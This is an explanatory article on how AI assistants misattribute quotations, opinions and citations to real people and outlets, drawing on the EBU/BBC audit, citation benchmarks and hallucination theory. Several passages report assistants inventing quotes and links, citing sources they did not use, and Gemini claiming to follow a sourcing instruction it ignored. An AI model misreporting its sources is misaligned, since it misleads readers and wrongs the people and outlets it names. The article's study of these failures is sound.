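# Harms from AI systems misattributing statements to real people and institutions

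## What it means to attribute words to a source

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity often report what others have said, for example that a minister called a deal fair or that a newspaper found a council had overspent. To attribute a statement is to say that a named person, organisation or document made it. A misattribution gets the words, the meaning, the speaker or the document wrong. Such errors can harm the person an answer is about, the source it names, and anyone who relies on the answer.

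An AI assistant can draw on text from its training and text it retrieves while answering. During training, a developer adjusts the numerical parameters of a language model until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. The trained model retains a statistical trace of that text but has no archive in which to look up who said what. In retrieval, the assistant searches the web or a database and gives the model the documents it finds, and the model writes with their text in view, often adding links. In both cases, the model composes the answer piece by piece, including any words in quotation marks, and nothing in that basic process forces those words to match a source.

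### What each kind of attribution promises

A writer who puts words in quotation marks and names a speaker commits to the speaker's exact wording. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, developed the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) with the BBC. Under its standard for quotations, an answer gives the speaker's words in their original order, names the right speaker, and makes clear that the words are verbatim. This applies to a two-word fragment as much as to a paragraph. Readers treat quoted words as evidence, weighing the choice of an adjective and repeating the phrase to others. This is why a quotation, in the EBU's phrase, "implies a much higher expectation of exactitude" than a paraphrase does.

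Someone who paraphrases a source claims to convey its meaning, including its strength and scope, in different words. When the Spanish broadcaster RTVE asked ChatGPT about Marine Le Pen, the answer described her party's leader, Jordan Bardella, as lacking "experience". The source had suggested that Bardella lacked "preparation", a different and arguably harsher criticism.

Attributing an opinion to a person or institution means claiming that they hold it. Finding the opinion in a document is not enough to support that claim. A newspaper page can contain the opinions of a columnist, an interviewee and people the interviewee disagrees with, and the newspaper may share none of them.

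Citing a document for a claim implies that the document exists and that it supports the claim, meaning that the cited passage states or entails it. ChatGPT failed to meet the more basic condition, existence, when the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked it whether Türkiye is in the EU. It linked to a Wikipedia article on "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040" that does not exist. The EU has no policy of that name either, so ChatGPT also attributed to the EU a plan it never adopted.

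Most attributions combine these forms. A sentence with quoted words, a named speaker and a link contains several claims, and one of them can be false even when the others are true.

### How attributions go wrong

The Toolkit's examples come from the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In that study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found a significant problem in almost half. The answers date from mid-2025, and newer models have since replaced those that produced them. The examples therefore show the kinds of error that occur but are weak evidence of how often current assistants make them.

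A fabricated quotation is text in quotation marks that the named source never said or wrote. The BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. The answer attributed one quotation to the Unite union and another to Birmingham City Council, the two sides of the dispute. Neither was in the sources cited for it, and one appeared under the heading "Key quotes". The evaluators concluded that both appeared to be made up. Their caution is reasonable because a quotation's absence from a cited page shows only that the citation is wrong. To establish that a union never said something, someone has to search everything it has published or ask it.

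An altered quotation partly matches what the source said. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as speaking of a "stupid trade war". According to the EBU, he said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." The evaluator at Radio-Canada had a plausible explanation. Several outlets had reported that Trudeau denounced a "stupid" trade war, so ChatGPT had probably presented the reporters' summary as his own words. Perplexity changed the meaning more when it quoted a passage on Türkiye as ending with the statement that EU membership criteria "remain unmet". The European Parliament had written that the criteria "are not up for negotiation". The misquotation turned Parliament's refusal to negotiate into a finding that Türkiye had failed to meet the criteria.

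AI systems sometimes quote words accurately but attribute them to the wrong person. Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, called the minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States "balanced and fair". ChatGPT attributed those words to President Volodymyr Zelensky, even though the article it cited named Svyrydenko. The EBU also includes misleading descriptions of a speaker in this category. For example, Perplexity quoted a "commentator" on Zelensky's clothes without mentioning that the commentator was a cousin of the US vice president, JD Vance.

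The remaining quotation error is the opposite one, in which the answer reproduces a source's exact words without quotation marks. An evaluator at the American broadcaster NPR found Perplexity mixing verbatim text and paraphrase in this way, so that a reader could not tell which words were the source's and which were Perplexity's.

The Toolkit gives misattributed opinion its own category because it can occur without quotation marks. When asked whether Hungary's Viktor Orbán was a dictator, Gemini wrote that "Critics, including SVT and other news sources" argued that Orbán's reforms had undermined democratic institutions. SVT, Sweden's public broadcaster, had not made that argument, and its evaluator called the answer "deeply troubling". Copilot similarly credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis linking climate change to the Los Angeles fires, when the claim came from Clair Barnes,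 a researcher at Imperial College London. Copilot mistook the outlet that reported the claim for the source that made it. Human readers make this mistake too, but a broadcaster that has to be impartial has more to lose from it than most.

### Hallucination, plagiarism and defamation

"Hallucination" usually means false content that a model presents as fact, and the Birmingham quotations fit that description. But most hallucinations don't attribute anything to anyone, such as when an assistant gets a city's population wrong. And some misattributions involve no invention by the model, such as when an assistant accurately copies a web page that misquotes a senator.

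Shi, Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction in *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies misleading model output. They separate claims about the world from claims about provenance, meaning who made a statement, in what document and when. Under provenance they list invented quotes and real citations that mislead the reader because they are used out of context, even though each element is accurate. Of the 50 benchmarks they surveyed, 42% tested claims about the world, and they judged attribution to be under-represented.

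The separation matters because a true statement can be attributed to the wrong source and a false one to the right source. Barnes's claim about climate change and fire risk may well be correct, but ZDF did not make it. When Radio-Canada asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot stated as fact that the United States was charging its trading partners what they charged it. This was the White House's account, which several economists had refuted. If Copilot had attributed it to the White House, the attribution would have been correct but the claim still false. A fact-checker who considers only whether the claim is true will pass the ZDF sentence and may well strike out an accurate report of what the White House said.

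Plagiarism withholds credit that someone has earned, while misattribution usually gives someone credit or blame they have not earned. The two overlap in unmarked quotations, which the NPR evaluator said "can be considered plagiarism". They also overlapped when Perplexity wrote "According to RTBF" for material that the Belgian broadcaster had largely taken from news agencies, which credited RTBF with reporting that agencies such as AFP had done.

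Defamation is a legal claim that requires a false statement, communicated to somebody else, that injures a reputation. Many misattributions don't injure anyone's reputation. For example, wrongly crediting Zelensky with calling a deal "balanced and fair", when a minister in his government said it, hardly harms him. A statement can also be defamatory without attributing words to anyone, such as a false accusation of theft that cites no source. Misattribution and defamation overlap when invented words make their supposed speaker look bad, or when an invented accusation is credited to a real newspaper.

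### Who gets hurt

The SVT sentence affects three parties. Gemini's answer presents Orbán as having been criticized by a national broadcaster. SVT is falsely quoted, and has grounds for complaint whether or not the criticism of Orbán is fair. The reader comes away with a false belief about SVT, and probably gives the criticism more weight than if it had come from an unnamed critic.

These interests often diverge. If an assistant invents a glowing newspaper review of a restaurant, the restaurant gains while the newspaper and the diner lose. In the Trudeau example, Trudeau is both the source and the person spoken about. An invented link may involve no person spoken about, but it can still harm the named source. Gemini supplied addresses for articles by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that had never existed, and NRK worried that, on polarising topics, readers would conclude it had quietly deleted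 something. The genuine speaker can also lose, as Svyrydenko and Barnes did when others got the credit for their statements, though this loss is usually small.

The other two parties know what they did and said, so they can spot the error if they see it. The reader normally cannot, and has asked the assistant in order to avoid reading the sources. Gemini told CBC's evaluators what "CBC News reports highlight" about the Los Angeles fires and introduced its list of causes with "according to CBC News", but none of its five links led to CBC. A reader who trusts CBC would have extended that trust to text of unknown origin, with no link to CBC to check it against.

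### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose a politician says "I won't be voting for this bill" and an assistant writes, in quotation marks, "I will not vote for this bill". The meaning is the same, but by the EBU's standard of exact words in their original order, this is an altered quotation. That strict answer seems right, because readers take quotation marks to mean that the wording is exact. Still, a misquotation can be an error without doing much harm. The politician has little to complain of, and a US defamation claim would depend on whether the change materially altered the meaning. The reader loses slightly more, since a search for the sentence will find nothing and may suggest that the whole remark was invented. Trudeau's "stupid trade war" is close to a borderline case. One could argue that Trudeau was calling the trade war stupid, in which case ChatGPT produced a fair paraphrase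 that should not have been in quotation marks. The Toolkit, however, judges that the change altered the tone in a way that could mislead.

No translated quotation can meet the strict standard, because none contains the speaker's own words. Radio-Canada is the French-language service of Canada's public broadcaster, so the English phrases in the Trudeau example are presumably translations. A workable rule is that a translated quotation should be one that a competent bilingual reader would accept, and that the answer should disclose the translation. The EBU discloses a translation in one entry by printing Gemini's German phrase "Brückenkopf Putins in der EU" beside the English "Putin's bridgehead in the EU". Translating a remark back into its original language is riskier. If an American senator speaks in English, a German newspaper translates the remark, and an assistant translates the German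 back into English inside quotation marks, the result is an altered quotation, because an English original exists and the answer does not match it.

Satire can be misattributed even when the document is real and the cited passage contains the claim. Perplexity cited De Speld, a Dutch satirical site, on whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, without mentioning that the site is satirical. In an answer for Radio France, it used a humorous column to report that arriving in a Tesla at a left-wing family dinner could provoke hostility. The EBU classifies both as a poor choice of source. Both also meet the definition of misattribution, because a satirist is not asserting what they write, and an answer that reports it as an assertion gets the meaning wrong even if it quotes every word correctly. If an assistant repeats a satirist's made-up remarks by a real politician as genuine, the result is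 a fabricated quotation, even though a human invented the remarks.

### Invented words on request

A user may also ask an AI assistant to invent a statement, such as a concession speech the losing candidate never gave or Napoleon's review of a smartphone. When the assistant complies, nobody has misattributed anything, because nobody in the conversation believes the words are real. But if someone then posts the concession speech without explaining that it was invented, it becomes a fabricated quotation.

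Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to impersonate real people or organisations in order to "falsely attribute content", but exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". A separate rule on elections covers fabricated statements that seem to come from a real candidate, official or news outlet. The policy has been in force since 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

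Anthropic gives its model Claude narrower instructions in the system prompt, a text that the company places ahead of every conversation in its own apps. The version of 9 November 2026, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), instructs Claude to avoid creative writing about real, named public figures and "persuasive content that attributes fictional quotes to real public figures". The same wording appears in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), and the rule on persuasive content was already in the 2025 edition of Anthropic's *System prompts*. A clearly labelled comic monologue for a sitting president would therefore comply with the policy but conflict with the prompt. It is hard to tell from the text how strict the prompt's rule is. The Opus 5 prompt also instructs Claude to decline only where there is a "concrete, specific risk of serious harm", and it places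 playful requests below that bar. "Avoids" is also softer than the "NEVER" that Anthropic uses for child safety.

The prompt also covers only some uses of Claude. In the current edition of *System prompts*, Anthropic says that it publishes one version, used in some chats with web search turned off, and that the updates do not apply to developers who use Claude through its API. The programmer Simon Willison, who tracks these prompts, complained in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) that crucial portions remain unpublished. The restriction he describes also affects genuine quotation. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic bars Claude from reproducing passages from books and articles "in whole or in part". Read literally, that would rule out quoting a single sentence of a news report, and it pushes the model towards paraphrase.

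OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, contain no rule aimed at fictional quotations. They prohibit defamation, deceit, impersonation and uses of a person's likeness that could "confuse authenticity", and they commit OpenAI to users' freedom to create. Under OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions*, a campaign may have ChatGPT help draft a speech that a person will deliver. As in ordinary speechwriting, the speaker adopts the words by saying them. Under OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms*, an advertiser may not create an unauthorised endorsement. OpenAI thus distinguishes between honest and deceptive use, whereas Anthropic's prompt also steers the model away from a whole type of content.

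The first argument for a limit like Anthropic's is that a label marking text as invented can be removed after the text leaves the conversation. The model can't prevent this, and a convincing speech in a politician's style is most useful to someone who plans to remove the label. The harm also falls on the politician, who never agreed to the speech, rather than on the user who wanted it. Persuasive writing makes the problem worse because an invented quotation relies on the speaker's authority, so it works only to the extent that people believe the speaker said it.

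The case against a rule on invented statements by public figures is that inventing speech for the powerful is one of the oldest forms of political comedy, and historical novelists, teachers and debate coaches do it daily. Fiction that is disclosed as fiction deceives nobody. Such a rule also protects the people best able to issue a denial, and a determined forger can write the speech by hand or use another product. OpenAI made a free-speech argument about video in October 2025, after the family of Martin Luther King Jr. objected to clips made with its generator Sora. The company promised stronger guardrails for historical figures and let estates opt out, but maintained that there are "strong free speech interests" in depicting them, as quoted in MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). King's daughter Bernice asked, "Please stop," according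 to Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback*.

Anthropic's instruction to avoid invented quotations in persuasive writing is easy to defend, because such a quotation looks identical to a real one once someone copies it elsewhere. The other half of the instruction, to avoid all creative writing about public figures, is much harder to justify as a guard against misattribution. Napoleon's opinion of a smartphone will fool no one, even without a label. A better test would be how easily a passage could pass for a record of something the person said. Neither kind of rule would have helped in Birmingham, where the user asked an honest question about a strike and did not request fiction.

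## How attribution is measured and how often assistants get it wrong

Perplexity's answer about the Birmingham strike contained a third faulty quotation. It quoted Sharon Graham, general secretary of the Unite union, as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". According to the EBU, the linked BBC article reported her as saying that they could not afford "savage pay cuts" of that size "with no mitigation". The article exists and Graham did say something close to this, but the quoted wording is wrong.

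A study of attribution can check any of five things: whether the cited document exists, whether it supports the claim, whether the quoted words match, whether the named speaker said them, and whether the model used the document when it wrote the answer. A program can test whether the document exists by requesting its web address, and can test the wording by searching the page for the quoted text. Checking whether the document supports the claim, or whether the named speaker said the words, requires a human reader or a model. Comparing the answer with the document cannot establish whether the model used it, because that depends on how the model produced the text. Most published error rates cover only one or two of these checks, so figures from under 1% to over 90% can all be accurate.

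### Support, recall and precision

Researchers most often check whether the source supports the statement. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines this standard and calls it "Attributable to Identified Sources". A statement meets it if an ordinary reader, shown the source passage, would agree that "According to this passage, [statement]".

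In the running example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "25 years old". The evaluator first interprets the reply in context as saying that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source passage gives his birth date, 25 February 1943, and the album's release, November 1968. It doesn't state his age, but the reply passes because a reader can work it out from those dates.

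Rashkin and colleagues had human raters apply the test in two stages. Raters first saw the system's output without the source and said whether they could understand it. They then saw the source and judged whether it supported everything in the output. The order matters because people who can already see the source fill in gaps in the output. A single unsupported detail, misleading wording or missing context was enough to fail the whole output.

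By design, the standard does not cover whether the source is true or reliable. An accurate report of a false web page passes. A claim taken from a satirical column might also pass, unless the rater counted the missing context against it.

Human rating is slow, so Gao, Yen and colleagues automated the support check in ALCE, a benchmark introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). A system answers a question and cites 100-word passages after each sentence. A separate model then judges whether the passages entail the sentence, meaning the sentence must be true if the passages are. ALCE computes two scores from these judgments.

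Citation recall measures how much of an answer its citations support. A statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, entail it, and 0 otherwise. The answer's recall is the average of its statements' scores.

Citation precision measures what share of an answer's citations are useful. A citation scores 1 if its statement is fully supported and the citation is not irrelevant, and otherwise 0. A citation is irrelevant if it does not support the statement by itself and the statement's other citations support the statement just as well without it. The answer's precision is the average of its citations' scores.

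Take an answer with four statements and five citations, A to E:

| Statement | Citations | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The council raised its tax by 8%. | A | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2. The increase took effect in April. | B | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 3. The tax rose twice as fast as local wages. | C and D | Yes, by both together | 2 of 2 |
| 4. Most residents opposed the increase. | E | No | 0 of 1 |

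Three of the four statements have support, so recall is 3/4. The third statement needs both passage C, which gives the tax increase, and passage D, which gives the growth in wages, so both are relevant. Four of the five citations count, so precision is 4/5. If the assistant added an irrelevant sixth citation to the first statement, recall would stay at 3/4 and precision would fall to 4/6.

The scoring gives every citation for a failed statement a 0, even one that supports most of the statement. The automatic judge matched human raters on only 85.1% of recall judgments and 77.6% of precision judgments, so a gap of a few points between two systems means little. A system can also get almost perfect citation scores by copying out the top search result and citing it, so Gao and colleagues graded fluency and correctness as well.

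These results are now out of date. On one set of factual questions, the 2023 version of ChatGPT had a citation recall of 73.6% and a citation precision of 72.5% when it was given five passages to work from. When it answered from memory and a program attached the best-matching passage afterwards, both scores fell to 26.7%.

### Supported but misquoted

ALCE would probably give the Graham sentence full marks because its judge compares meaning, and someone who can't afford savage pay cuts presumably can't withstand drastic pay reductions. But a search of the BBC article for Perplexity's quotation finds no match. One could also object to the meaning, since "mitigation" of a pay cut need not be compensation. Even if every substituted word were a perfect synonym, though, the quotation would still be false, and a support check could not detect that.

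Word matching doesn't check who said the words. "Balanced and fair" appears in the article that ChatGPT cited for Zelensky's view of the minerals deal, so the phrase would pass a text search even though a minister said it. Exact matching also needs an agreed original. In one answer, Gemini quoted a Radio France comedy segment as "ce n'est pas un coucou nazi, non, non", but the broadcaster's transcript has "c'était pas un 'coucou nazi'". A strict matcher would correctly reject this because Gemini changed the tense and added words. It would also reject a quotation that only restored the "ne" that French speakers drop in conversation. A usable matcher needs rules for punctuation, ellipses and tidied-up speech, and it can't match translated quotations at all.

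Researchers have studied this much less than support. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) is a survey of 134 papers on generating text with evidence, nearly all from before 2025. Three-quarters dealt with citations and only 13% with quotations. Most treated a whole document or paragraph as the unit of evidence, which is too coarse to check whether someone said "savage" or "drastic".

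### Citations the model did not use

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the assistant answers "Berlin" with a link to a page that names Berlin as the capital. The model may have taken the answer from that page. It may also have produced the answer from its training and then attached a page that agreed, which makes the citation post-rationalised. The output is identical either way. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, argue that a good citation needs more than support: the document must also have influenced the statement. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for answering with retrieved documents.)

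They tested this on Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained specifically to answer from documents and cite them. They first gave it real users' questions, each with five Wikipedia passages, and recorded its answers and citations. Then they took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted it at the end of a different document, where it had no context, and asked the question again with the altered document among the passages. A model that cites only what it has used should rarely cite a document for a stray phrase.

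Command R+ cited the doctored document in 116 of 936 cases (12%) when the document was random. The rate was 57% when the model had classed the document as relevant but had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had already cited it for some other point.

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations being post-rationalised, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The 57% is how often the model cited one kind of altered passage. This is good evidence that post-rationalisation happens, but it does not show what share of ordinary citations are post-rationalised. Citing an altered passage was also sometimes reasonable. A passage about penguins with "Emperor penguin" added at the end is arguably a slightly better source on emperor penguins than the original, and the low rate for random documents suggests that the model was doing more than matching words. Wallat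 and colleagues acknowledge that other models need testing and that their test assumes the insertion does not change how the model reaches its answer.

It is also less clear who is harmed. If the page supports the answer, the named source has no complaint. The reader is slightly misled, because the link looks like the origin of the claim when the assistant chose the page for agreeing with it. The larger danger is that a model matching pages to an answer it already has will sometimes pick one that merely contains the right word. In the Berlin example, that could be a page praising the city's nightlife.

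### The BBC and EBU study

The study behind the Birmingham example is one of the largest tests of how consumer assistants treat their sources. The 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of the four assistants 30 core questions between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the organisers did not pick them for difficulty. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant wrote each one. They marked problems with accuracy, quotations, sourcing, opinion and context as absent, minor or significant. For accuracy, "significant" meant the error could materially mislead a reader.

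Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, ahead of accuracy problems at 20%. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation.

| Assistant | Answers with quotations | Significant quotation problem | Significant sourcing problem (all answers) | Any significant problem (all answers) |
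|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 262 | 11% | 24% | 36% |
| Copilot | 190 | 4% | 15% | 37% |
| Gemini | 290 | 20% | 72% | 76% |
| Perplexity | 311 | 11% | 15% | 30% |
| All four | 1,053 | 12% | 31% | 45% |

The 12% is a share of answers that contain quotations, not of the quotations themselves, so an answer counts once however many of its quotations are faulty. The figure excludes the Birmingham answer, because that came from an extra question the BBC added. It also excludes minor faults. The EBU counted lesser quotation problems in another 28% of these answers and no problem in 55%. The evaluators compared each quotation with the source cited for it, so a genuine quotation with the wrong link could fail. Of the 128 answers with significant quotation problems, 87 had at least one such problem where the assistant was citing the evaluator's own broadcaster.

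The sourcing figure depends heavily on Gemini, which accounts for 483 of the 848 failures. Without Gemini, the rate would be 18%. The category is also broad: it includes links that do not support the claim and answers with no direct links, which made up 42% of Gemini's answers. A missing link leaves the reader unable to check the answer, but it doesn't misattribute a statement to anyone. Gemini's wrong or uncheckable claims about its sources were worse for the broadcasters. They appeared in 54% of its answers, as when it credited CBC News without linking to CBC. No other assistant made such claims in more than 4% of answers.

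The wording of the prompts probably contributed. Every question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and the EBU suspects that Gemini claimed to follow it without doing so. Few people talk to an assistant this way, so the 54% likely overstates how often Gemini falsely credited a news outlet in ordinary use. But the instruction can't be the whole explanation, because the other three assistants received it too. On the other hand, the assistants' results may have been better than they would be in ordinary use, because many of the broadcasters normally block assistants from reading their sites and lifted the blocks for the test.

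The journalists who rated the answers were often judging how an assistant had used their own outlet's work, which makes them well placed to spot a subtle misquotation but also gives them a stake in the result. Public broadcasters are losing audiences to these products, and CBC/Radio-Canada is suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names prevents favouritism between them, but not harshness towards AI in general. The organisers supplied shared definitions and examples, and project teams rechecked every significant issue. Even so, among answers that included quotations, the share with significant problems ranged from 2% at one broadcaster to 25% at another. Small samples explain some of that range, and differences in strictness probably explain some too. The quotation figure seems more reliable than most of the others, because checking whether certain words appear in a linked article takes much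 less judgement than deciding whether an answer gives "sufficient context".

The study didn't include the same checks on summaries written by people, such as those from news agencies, so it can't show whether 12% is worse than what readers got before.

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024, before the EBU's. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's sample with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, a drop that large is unlikely to be chance, but the fall in accuracy problems from 31% to 25% could be. Gemini's rate of sourcing problems stayed near 47%, while the other three assistants' rates fell to between 10% and 15%. The two tests were not identical, however. The BBC had used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round. In the second, the organisers had to fix the questions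 further in advance, so they were less likely to be about fast-moving stories, where assistants do badly. The EBU published no separate before-and-after figure for quotations.

### Finding the source of a real passage

An earlier test measured whether AI search tools could identify the source of a news excerpt. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published the results in March 2025 in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Researchers took one excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers, and asked eight tools for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. The tools were ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and its paid version, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Gemini, and two versions of xAI's Grok. The researchers chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original within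 the first three results.

Plagiarism Today's *AI Search Fails at Citation* (2025) explains that an answer counted as completely correct only if all four details were right. Fortune (2025) reported that the tools together answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, and eWeek reported individual error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The tools invented links and often credited a syndicated or copied version instead of the original. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee accurate citation.

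These rates are far higher than the EBU's, but they measure something different. The tools were given genuine passages and had to identify the source, which a reader checking an unfamiliar quotation might well ask an assistant to do. Most people don't use assistants this way, and some of the publishers blocked the tools' web crawlers. Failing this test shows that a tool is bad at tracing a passage, but not how often it would misquote the same article in a summary.

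### What audits found in 2026

Newer audits have concentrated on links and references, especially those from deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether the cited web addresses exist. Their program requested each address and looked up any dead pages in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to see whether they had once existed. They counted a dead address as invented if the archive had no copy. This will sometimes misclassify a real address, because the archive has never stored some real pages.

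Across ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, between 3% and 13% of the addresses were apparently invented. The rate was 10.7% for research agents and 4.8% for ordinary assistants with search, but almost all of that gap comes from one product. Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent invented 13.3% of its addresses and supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the ordinary search models. On a separate set of expert questions, dead links of either kind made up 4.2% of the total for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate rose to 17.4% on health and medicine. All of these models have since been superseded.

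A reference can have a working link and still not support the claim it is cited for. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark that gives AI agents unsolved biomedical questions, checks whether their references exist and whether they support the claims. Only about 35 of 4,863 references (0.7%) were invented. DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 invented almost none, while about 15% of GLM-5.1's did not exist, mostly made-up clinical trial numbers. Of the real references, 15.9% did not support the claim. That figure may be somewhat high, because the judge, GLM-5.1, read only titles and abstracts and would miss support in the body of a paper. GLM-5.1 was also one of the models being tested.

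Wrong references of this kind are arguably more harmful than invented ones, which readers can detect when the link leads to an error page. If the link instead leads to a respectable paper by real scientists, readers have to read the paper to learn that the scientists never made the claim.

Misattribution is also harder to measure in research agents than in a single assistant, because errors can enter at several stages. In many of these agents, one model plans the work, several others search and write notes, and another writes the report from the notes. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a way to trace where mistakes enter. Human annotators check whether a sentence in the finished report is faithful to the notes and carries the right citation from them. This isolates errors made by the model that writes the report, but a sentence can pass the check and still misquote its original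 source if a searching model garbled the quotation in its notes. An audit of the whole system therefore has to check the report against the original documents.

Other recent tests of current assistants are more encouraging, but they mostly measure whether chatbots get facts right, and a chatbot can do that while crediting the wrong source. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that they answered many of the questions reliably but were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources. None of the report's five criteria covers quotations. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in January 2026. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False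 Claim Monitor* (2026). In a later test by NPR and NewsGuard, popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by foreign states (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*).

No known audit of quotations is newer than the EBU's. In April 2026 Rao and colleagues listed quoted text that does not appear on the cited page among the problems that still need systematic study. The 12% figure from mid-2025 is therefore the best available, and it describes free products running models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Today's assistants may well do better, given how much they have improved at other tasks, but nobody appears to have measured by how much. Much of a new audit could be automated at low cost. A program could extract each quotation, open the linked page and search for the words, while people checked the speaker, the context and the cases where the page would not open.

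## Why language models lose track of who said what

An assistant can misattribute a statement when it writes from memory or when it has the right document but misreports it. Errors from memory begin in training.

### What training leaves behind

Suppose a local newspaper quoted a councillor named Reed as calling a planned bypass "a waste of everyone's money". If the article is in a model's training data, training adjusts the model's parameters to make the article's wording slightly more probable, and later text changes the same parameters again. This process normally stores no record linking the remark to Reed, the newspaper or the date.

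How much a model retains depends largely on repetition. It can recite the Gettysburg Address and name Lincoln because thousands of documents pair the two. From a single article about a bypass, it may retain little more than how councillors tend to talk about roads and money. If a user later asks what Reed said, the model may begin "Reed said" and open a quotation mark. Ordinary text almost always continues with a quotation there, rather than an admission that the writer has forgotten the words, so the model produces a sentence that a councillor might say. Shi and colleagues explain invented references in much the same way, as the product of training that rewarded "citation-shaped completions".

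In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's PhD dissertation. The real title is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, and the university was Carnegie Mellon. ChatGPT got the university right but gave the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek named a thesis on algebraic methods from Harvard, and Llama named one on learning and playing games from MIT. All three chatbots invented titles that would suit a machine learning theorist, reproducing the kind of thing Kalai writes but not the title itself.

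Models also copy false attributions from their training data. People online credit Einstein and Churchill with many remarks that neither man made, and a model trained on that text will tend to repeat the misattributions.

### Why clean data would not be enough

Kalai and his co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, argue that a model would invent facts even if everything in its training data were true. Their argument extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala.

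If many of the birthdays mentioned in a large body of text appear only once, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. Alan Turing estimated that the probability that the next observation will be new is roughly the share of observations that occur exactly once. If that share is 20%, a model that closely matches the distribution of its training text will give about 20% of its probability to birthdays that aren't in the text. The text doesn't show which of those are true, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so almost all of that 20% goes to errors.

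The formal result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to its more likely answers and the probability those answers have in the training distribution. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, the middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the floor is 18% minus δ.

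Kalai and colleagues derive a more general bound by comparing writing with a yes-or-no test of whether statements are true. The test has equal numbers of true statements and random false ones, and the model's answer counts as "yes" if it gives a statement a probability above a set threshold. The model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate on this test, minus small corrections. A model does well on the test for spelling and rarely misspells words because spelling follows patterns it can learn, but it does badly at both judging and writing birthdays because they follow no pattern.

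Like a birthday, Reed's remark appears once and can't be worked out from anything else. But the theorem assumes that facts are independent of one another, that each question has a single right answer with a single wording, and that the training data contain the kind of questions users will ask. Quotations fit these assumptions poorly, because a politician's past statements help predict what they will say next. This predictability probably doesn't help a model much. Knowing Reed's views narrows the possibilities to sentences she might have said, but there are far more than 364 of those, and the invented ones become more convincing.

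The most important assumption is calibration, meaning that δ is small. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on simple models that choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained these models on film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. Such a model can easily attribute one director's film to another. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the rate of false records rose from about 0 to about 50%. The simple version of the argument predicts twice that rate, but the result is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration also rose.

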